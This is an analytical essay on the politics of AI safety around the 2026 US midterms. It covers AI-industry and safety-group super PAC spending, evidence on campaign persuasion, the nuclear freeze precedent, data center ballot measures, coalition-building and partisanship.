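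Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups in favor of safety rules spent about $19 million in total, including $15 million that Public First spent on his behalf, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores's supporters complained that the attack advertisements left out his AI law and criticized his past job at the software company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is a donor to Leading the Future.

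On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, 39.1% to 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Lasher, who had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, had been the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

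Leading the Future spent $8 million and got a congressman who wanted much the same AI rules as Bores, the man it defeated. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors safety rules, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he says that Bores was polling in single digits before they began. Bores's later rise in the polls is evidence that attacks don't always destroy a candidate. It doesn't show that the backlash caused the rise, because Bores also had $19 million of advertising in his favor.

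The defeat did more damage to Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after OpenAI's staff protested strongly. In October, Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. In June, organizers had also launched a super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to use tech workers' money to oppose groups like Leading the Future. A big donor to a political network can thus lose the goodwill of employees or political allies, even when the network's side wins.

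### Why win rates show little

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 11 backed by Public First had won their primaries. Fox News reported that Leading the Future publicized its early wins and cited them as a reason to expand. But a group can get a record like that by backing candidates who were already likely to win. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its support changes no votes.

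Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 fits this explanation well. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the group put most of its money behind candidates who were expected to win, and that most of those it backed in competitive races lost. Supporting a safe incumbent doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may buy access to her later.

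By mid-2026, candidates backed by Public First's super PACs had won ten of 11 primaries, but more than half of the super PACs' spending had gone to Bores, the one candidate who lost.

The national swing to the Democrats affected the results in November far more than any AI group could. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost her seat. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, described the defeat as the industry's largest failure of the general election. Bloomberg counted $4.1 million of support for her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico article by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, counted $4.8 million from two campaign arms of a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. Carson said the loss proved that supporting data centers can't help a candidate. But Republicans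 were losing across the country, and nobody knows how Graham would have done without the money.

The same caution applies to losses on the other side. In a Florida district, Public First's Republican affiliate spent about $1.6 million to help Scott Singer win his primary, nearly half of it on attacking a rival. Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. The result is weak evidence about the role of AI, since Democrats were winning close races almost everywhere.

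Winners may also disagree with the groups that helped them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal AI safeguards.

### What advertising can change

Experiments are better evidence than election results, because researchers can compare voters a campaign contacted with similar voters it did not. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 such experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns tried to persuade voters through mail, phone calls, visits and advertisements.

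| Type of election | Average effect on the vote, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

In the last two months before a general election, a campaign persuades only about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Earlier contact can move opinion by a couple of points if researchers measure it immediately, but the effect fades before election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that most voters need to know only a candidate's party to decide. Primary candidates all belong to the same party, so advertisements have more potential to sway voters. However, the evidence on primaries comes from only five studies, whose seven estimates differ widely, and the average effect could be zero.

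The experiments also include few tests of television advertising, on which super PACs spend heavily. The best guess for television's effect is also zero, but it is less certain.

These results suggest that AI groups should put their money into primaries, as both networks mostly did. The millions spent on Graham in the last weeks of a general election probably moved very few votes. In Manhattan, an effect of 4.5 points against Bores would have been enough to decide the race, which he lost by about four. But the advertisements in his favor may have had at least as large an effect, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the advertisements against him caused his defeat.

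Kalla and Broockman found one exception that could matter for AI. Campaigns can sometimes persuade general-election voters if the opponent holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign works hard to identify the voters who care about it. A candidate who opposed all safety tests for frontier models might be vulnerable. But few candidates take that position, and even Leading the Future says it wants "strong and smart guardrails."

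### Whether the threat worked

Campaign money can frighten legislators even when it doesn't win elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. After the midterms, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear their voters more than the industry's money.

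Members of Congress put forward stronger AI bills in late 2026 than before the Bores race, so the threat did not stop them from doing so. But a bill's sponsors are its most committed supporters, and a threat would most affect undecided members. Researchers could compare members who face a competitive primary in 2028 with retiring members. If the two groups held similar views on AI but only the retiring members voted for strict safety rules, the threat would be a likely explanation.

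To block a bill, the industry also needs to frighten only enough senators to keep it below 60 votes. Leading the Future's spokesman brought up that threshold himself after the midterms.

### What a donation to Bores was worth

In October 2025, Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving, published an estimate of how much a donation would improve Bores's chances. *Epistemic Spot Check* (MichaelDickens, 2025) rebuilt the calculation, whose central idea is that extra votes matter only if the candidate would otherwise lose narrowly.

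The winner's lead over the runner-up could be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance that it is under one point is 1/30. With three candidates then in the race, Bores had a 2/3 chance of being in the top two, and an even chance of being the one just behind:

1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

One percentage point of an expected 90,000 votes is 900 votes, which cost $270,000 at $300 each, so raising his chance of winning by one percentage point costs about $243,000. Neyman also assumed that early donations are worth twice as much because they attract endorsements, then took 10% off their value in case they provoked the other side to spend more. These adjustments bring the cost to about $135,000 per percentage point.

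The $300 figure is the weakest input. Neyman got it by tripling the $100 figure that experts casually mention, because New York is expensive. MichaelDickens thought this was reasonable but very uncertain, and he estimated that a percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000.

The election result allows a rough check of Neyman's estimate of $300 per vote. If turnout was again about 90,000, Bores received around 31,500 votes. At $300 each, the $19 million that outside groups spent on him should have bought 63,000 votes, twice his total. Neyman's estimate was for early donations to the campaign itself, which may win more votes per dollar than late super PAC spending. Still, the cost per vote clearly rises steeply when so much money enters one race.

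The calculation also covers only the chance of winning the election. MichaelDickens notes that donors want to know how much a seat in Congress reduces the risk of extinction, which is much harder to estimate. At $135,000 per percentage point, a whole seat would cost $13.5 million. To match a health charity that saves a life for every $5,000, winning the seat would have to prevent 2,700 expected deaths, which means lowering the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by about 1 in 3 million. If a strong federal law would lower that chance by 1 in 500, Bores would have to raise the law's chance of passing by only 1 in 6,000.

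One well-informed member of Congress might easily do that. But nobody can measure effects this small, and a donor should also consider that a costly defeat could persuade other legislators that AI safety is politically dangerous, making the law less likely.

### Companies that pay for their own regulation

Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. A company that pays to elect its future regulators has a conflict of interest, even if it sincerely fears a catastrophe. Leading the Future's donors have the opposite conflict, since they have invested in companies that strict rules would slow down.

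Secrecy makes the problem worse. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit like Public First Action doesn't have to, and a super PAC funded by such a nonprofit can report only the nonprofit's name. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit affiliate. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to Public First Action, but Scripps News reported that half of the group's $80 million came from the company, which would be $40 million. Without a list of donors, outsiders can't confirm how much Anthropic gave.

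Public First responds that Anthropic restricted its $20 million to educating the public about AI policy, so none of it pays for election campaigns. Carson adds that employees of OpenAI and Google have also given, and that people across the political spectrum want government to take an interest in powerful models. The filings partly support him, showing that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to one of the group's super PACs in the second quarter of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million.

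The restriction on Anthropic's gift is a weaker defense than it sounds. If a group plans to spend $20 million each on education and elections, a company that pays for all the education frees other donors' money for elections. Donations from employees of rival companies are better evidence that the network doesn't serve Anthropic alone.

Refusing all company money would also have a drawback, because Leading the Future could then outspend its opponents in primaries, where advertising is most likely to work. Publishing donors' names would hurt Public First less. It might lose some donors, particularly people who work for companies that oppose its aims, but voters could then judge whose interests it serves.

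## Building a movement and choosing allies

Campaigners who can't match the AI industry's spending can instead persuade legislators privately with expert advice, or organize so many voters that legislators are afraid to ignore them.

### Quiet persuasion and mass pressure

A law on frontier AI has to specify which models it covers, who tests them and what happens when one fails. An expert in a senator's office can negotiate those details, giving up one clause to save another, which a crowd can't do. Private advice also lets politicians change their minds without seeming to give in. Nobody had marched for monitors inside AI companies when Senator Adam Schiff backed them, one day after Dario Amodei proposed them in an essay.

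Mass campaigns also tempt organizers to use whatever message works. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public for any message that will turn people against AI. This tactic could also weaken safety campaigns, because people who joined over electricity bills may leave once their bills fall.

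But expert advice has already failed under conditions about as favorable as campaigners can hope for. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Two days later, President Trump said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Trump may still listen to voters even if he ignores the heads of the leading companies.

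Mass pressure may also be the only way to win measures that require great sacrifice, because few leaders would accept them after just a private briefing. For example, Joep Meindertsma, founder of the protest group PauseAI, wants a global treaty that pauses AI development until researchers know how to keep control, according to Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*.

The best recent example of successful public pressure is the defeat of a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen credits "massive public pressure." But governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, and blocking a measure is easier than passing one.

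Expert drafting and public pressure can work together if the public asks for the law the experts have drafted. Suppose an expert law would remove 20% of the risk but has a 5% chance of passing, while a popular but vague law would remove 2% and has a 30% chance. The expected reductions are 1% and 0.6%. If public pressure raised the expert law's chance to 15%, its expected reduction would be 3%. If the public pressed for the vague law instead and Congress then lost interest, the campaign would have done worse than the experts alone.

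### Whether radicals help moderates

Some activists want to do more than march. Through PauseAI, Guido Reichstadter met another activist who shared his interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), he later helped found Stop AI and began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes how members of Pull The Plug, a group of about 300, disrupted a dinner in Britain where an Nvidia executive was speaking.

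Such groups might help more cautious ones. A request for outside audits looks mild next to a demand for a permanent ban, so an official under pressure might prefer to deal with the people asking for audits. Sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*.

Experiments partly support the idea that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online studies with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more if they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as damaging property. Radical goals did not have this effect. Similarly, in surveys taken before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth, a moderate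 group.

However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests, such as blocking highways, reduced support for the movements that used them. Both findings can be true, since a disruptive group may lose support while a more moderate group in the same movement gains it. If they apply to AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little for PauseAI, but its disruptions might help PauseAI as long as voters can tell the two groups apart, which many probably can't. These studies also measured sympathy for activists, which may not lead legislators to vote for the activists' bills.

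### The nuclear freeze

AI campaigners' favorite precedent is the American movement for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!*, in The Nation, urges AI campaigners to copy the movement and attributes much of its appeal to this single demand. People could understand the demand without knowing the differences between missiles, and it did not require either country to disarm first.

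Local activists put the proposal on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts that year, and it won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later freeze measures passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. The House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the United States never adopted a freeze.

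By then the movement was becoming a Democratic cause. Every major candidate in the party's 1984 presidential primary endorsed a freeze. Reagan, who had not endorsed one, then won 49 states against Walter Mondale, and many people concluded that voters had rejected the freeze. Randy Kehler, who had helped put the first freeze measures on the ballot, regretted siding with politicians who had backed the freeze mainly to express their dislike of Reagan.

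Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Henry Maar concludes in his history of it that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. Reagan's advisers took the movement seriously. His national security adviser thought it might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge," and did not want the activists to know they had the White House's attention. In April 1982, as support for a freeze surged, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

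Many conservatives credit Reagan's military build-up instead. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed course in late 1983 because several events had made an accidental war seem close. One was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." A freeze activist led the film's publicity campaign, but Reagan saw the film before it aired, so the publicity can't explain his reaction.

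The movement clearly affected what Reagan said, but the evidence that it affected the treaties is weaker. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, after the movement had faded, and he had strong reasons of his own to cut military spending. A popular movement probably made it easier for Reagan to sign an agreement with him. That would be an achievement, but the agreement came years after the rally and depended on a change of Soviet leader. AI campaigners who expect a dangerous system within a few years may not have that long.

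### Irreplaceable

Veterans of climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement launched Irreplaceable on August 28, 2026, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for its October 20 protest, invokes the Central Park rally. But the two campaigns differ in important ways.

| | Nuclear freeze | Irreplaceable |
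|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | "Freeze AI Now," within a broader program |
| Who would have to stop | The United States and the Soviet Union | Companies subject to American federal law |
| Early show of support | 59% of the vote in Massachusetts districts, 1980 | Student walkouts, with more than 50 sites expected, 2026 |
| Americans naming the issue as most important | 24%, December 1983 | 1% of midterm voters, for AI in general |

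The figures in the last row come from different questions, and the 24% came days after 100 million people watched *The Day After*. In July, the share had been about a quarter as large. Still, the gap is wide enough to show how far Irreplaceable has to go. Turnout in October was also modest. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus near New York City.

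On its home page, Irreplaceable asks for "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. This broad program attracted people with different concerns. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organizer who wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centers. Students in Tallahassee focused on surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union demanded "schools, not screens," according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). A governor could satisfy all three groups without restricting frontier development, a kind of partial concession that Forsberg's single demand made harder.

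The freeze also bound both superpowers, which answered the charge that it would help an enemy. Irreplaceable's plan covers only federal law. One of its partners, Stop the AI Race, comes closer to Forsberg's model by calling for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. The group drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters in mid-November, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

Irreplaceable wants a freeze now, but its *Our Plan* sets out a slow route. The group intends to build a base in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and push a new president and Congress to act in the first hundred days of 2029, with binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030. The timetable is realistic about elections, but if Congress copied the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI draft, a law passed in April 2029 would not take full effect until October 2030.

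Opponents can also attack a movement's funding or claim that outsiders control it. Reagan called the nuclear freeze campaign a Soviet plot, although the FBI and CIA found no evidence for this. Protos, which is hostile to Irreplaceable, reports that the group offered organizers $2,000 a week, that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and that it does not disclose its donors. Paying organizers doesn't make the volunteers' views less sincere, but Irreplaceable could most easily answer suspicions about outside control by publishing a list of its donors.

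### What voters decided about data centers

Opponents of data centers have won far more votes than any campaign against superintelligence. On November 3, 2026, voters sided with them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

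Other reports give different totals. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave an early count of at least 33 out of 41. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions, citing Redbud Consulting (which it calls "Rosebud"). Before the election, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reported that at least 44 municipalities were expected to vote.

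Part of the confusion comes from counting the defeat of a measure favoring data centers as an approved restriction. Voters passed 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them, for a total of 40. The widely quoted figure of 21 restrictions in Ohio combines 15 approvals with six defeats of measures favoring data centers. The figure of 44 seems to mix the two as well, because FOX 2 Detroit lists New Jersey and Nevada among the states that approved restrictions, though voters there only rejected proposals favoring data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also drew on county election offices and local news reports, so it may have included contests that Ballotpedia left out.

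Only five of the 27 measures were full bans.

| Measures that voters approved | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, often for large facilities only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter-approval requirements and financial guarantees | 5 |
| Statements of opposition with no legal force | 2 |

Ballot measures limiting data centers probably have a tiny effect on AI development. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that most projects with permits will go ahead. Many of the limits apply only above 25 megawatts, and existing facilities may become more valuable because they face less new competition, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Companies can also build elsewhere; the Cato Institute cites Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

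Suppose local limits blocked 5% of the computing power that AI companies planned to have, and the companies replaced four-fifths of it elsewhere. They would have 1% less than planned, and if their computing power quadruples each year, they would make up the difference in under three days. If they replaced none of it, the delay would be about two weeks. Companies short of computing power might also cut cheaper services before the training of their best models.

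A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders supports, would have a larger effect but give companies a stronger reason to move training abroad. That could make a catastrophe more likely, because American inspectors would have less access and a foreign government might seize or copy the models. Congress could reduce that danger by imposing safety duties on American companies wherever they train.

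The people who fought data center projects could still be useful allies. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people involved in the opposition. Many had never tried to influence local government, but they learned to obtain public records and fill hearings. Ohio residents complained about bills, noise, water use and officials' secrecy. A public register of large data centers, listing their power use, chips and main customers, would serve these residents and let a regulator see where companies could train frontier models. The alliance would weaken once a developer agreed to pay for its own power or moved to another county.

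### Other possible allies

Unions want to protect jobs and working conditions. National Nurses United, a partner in the October walkout, opposes testing unproven AI on patients but accepts AI that helps nurses give better care. A union with that position could support independent testing before release and protection for employees who report dangers. Both would help prevent a catastrophe if they covered frontier developers. But a contract that prevents layoffs at a hospital doesn't stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. Unions also disagree with one another, since data centers provide jobs for electricians and construction workers.

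Child-safety groups want companies held responsible for harm their chatbots do to young users. They could back strict liability and safety tests before release, though a company could meet many of their demands by keeping children off its products. At least one group, Heat Initiative, has gone much further. On November 12, it joined Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing five AI companies (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They want a California court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models.

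The suit relies on a state law against unfair competition and on the companies' own warnings. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) notes that the suit cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A judge may well leave the decision on a freeze to legislators, but the case could still force the companies to explain under oath what they think the risks are.

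Two religious groups, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, signed a declaration in early 2026 that the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that the other signers included the actors' union, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signers called for labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

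Labels would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Denying AI legal personhood would at least keep a system from owning property. Criminal liability could do more, because an executive could go to prison even after a disaster far too large for the company to pay for. The alliance might break down over licensing, because someone who objects to replacing human beings would oppose even a perfectly safe superintelligence, while many safety researchers would welcome one.

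National-security conservatives mainly want to stay ahead of China. They can support limits on chip exports, protection against model theft, and tests of whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or build bioweapons. Most would resist a pause or a treaty that limits American companies. But the right is divided, and Steve Bannon signed a 2025 petition for a ban on superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

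Opponents can split a broad coalition by giving some of its members what they want. Suppose 62 senators would vote for a bill that lowers electricity costs and requires tests of frontier models, but only 50 would vote for the tests alone. If the industry offers to accept the electricity rules provided the sponsors drop the tests, some allies will take the deal. The energy bill that advanced in the Senate in November would already protect customers without requiring any tests. Safety campaigners therefore need their allies to promise early not to settle separately, and must offer them something in return, such as help with a fight over a local data center.

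### How a cause becomes partisan

Climate policy in the United States used to be less partisan. George H. W. Bush promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, supported a limit on carbon emissions. Republican support fell once a bill made the costs concrete. The House passed such a limit in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary the next year by a wide margin. He had other problems with his voters, but Republicans learned that agreeing with Democrats about the climate was risky. In 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law with no Republican votes.

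AI could follow the same path. The threatened industry has money and friends in the White House, and Trump now tells his supporters that critics of AI are part of a conspiracy. Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican candidate in 2028, called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. The administration has still used its own powers against particular models, and the control over AI that it rejects is mostly control it would have to share with Congress.

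Possible Democratic candidates are moving the other way. Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for a federal agency and criminal penalties, while Governor Gavin Newsom has both signed and vetoed AI safety bills. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote that companies were in a blind race to build "a death machine." Murphy also said the problem "can easily be solved," which suggests he has not yet faced the trade-offs. None of this commits a future president to a particular law.

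Data centers are adding to the partisan division. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers," and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on them. Yet voters in many conservative towns approved limits on data centers by large margins. Voters are less divided on the issue than politicians are, as they were on the nuclear freeze in 1980.

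Activist groups may themselves widen the gap. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners for its walkout, including the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, and none is recognizably conservative. In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A Republican who already supports testing might hesitate to ally with these groups. Republicans who have sponsored AI safety bills, such as Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Jay Obernolte, can make safety look like a conservative cause, which no progressive coalition could do.

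### What one party's support is worth

A party that adopts a cause can give it committee time, a place in the platform and staff in the next administration. If neither party adopts it, both may listen politely without voting for it. Democrats are about to control Congress, so safety campaigners need Democratic leaders to schedule any bill.

But the party can lose the next election. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is spread evenly over eight years, with a Democratic president for four and a Republican for four. A strong partisan law removes 20% of the risk under the Democrat and nothing under the Republican, who refuses to enforce it, so it removes 10% overall. A weaker bipartisan law removes 8% under both. On these invented figures, the partisan law is slightly better. But if three-quarters of the risk falls in the Republican's term, the partisan law removes only 5%, and the bipartisan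 law is better.

The 2022 climate law shows one way to lose such gains. It worked largely through tax credits, which Congress can change through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans ended many of the credits early, even though much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts. A licensing system for frontier AI would mostly fall outside that procedure, so repealing it would usually take 60 Senate votes. But a hostile president could still leave the licensing office without staff or appoint a director who approves everything.

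Under the same 60-vote rule, Democrats can't pass a licensing law alone in the next Congress because they will be four votes short. Democratic support can get a bill to the floor, but campaigners also need some Republican senators, who will probably want changes in return, such as chip controls or limits on the regulator's discretion. Some of these changes would weaken the law, but others would give a later Republican president a reason to enforce it.
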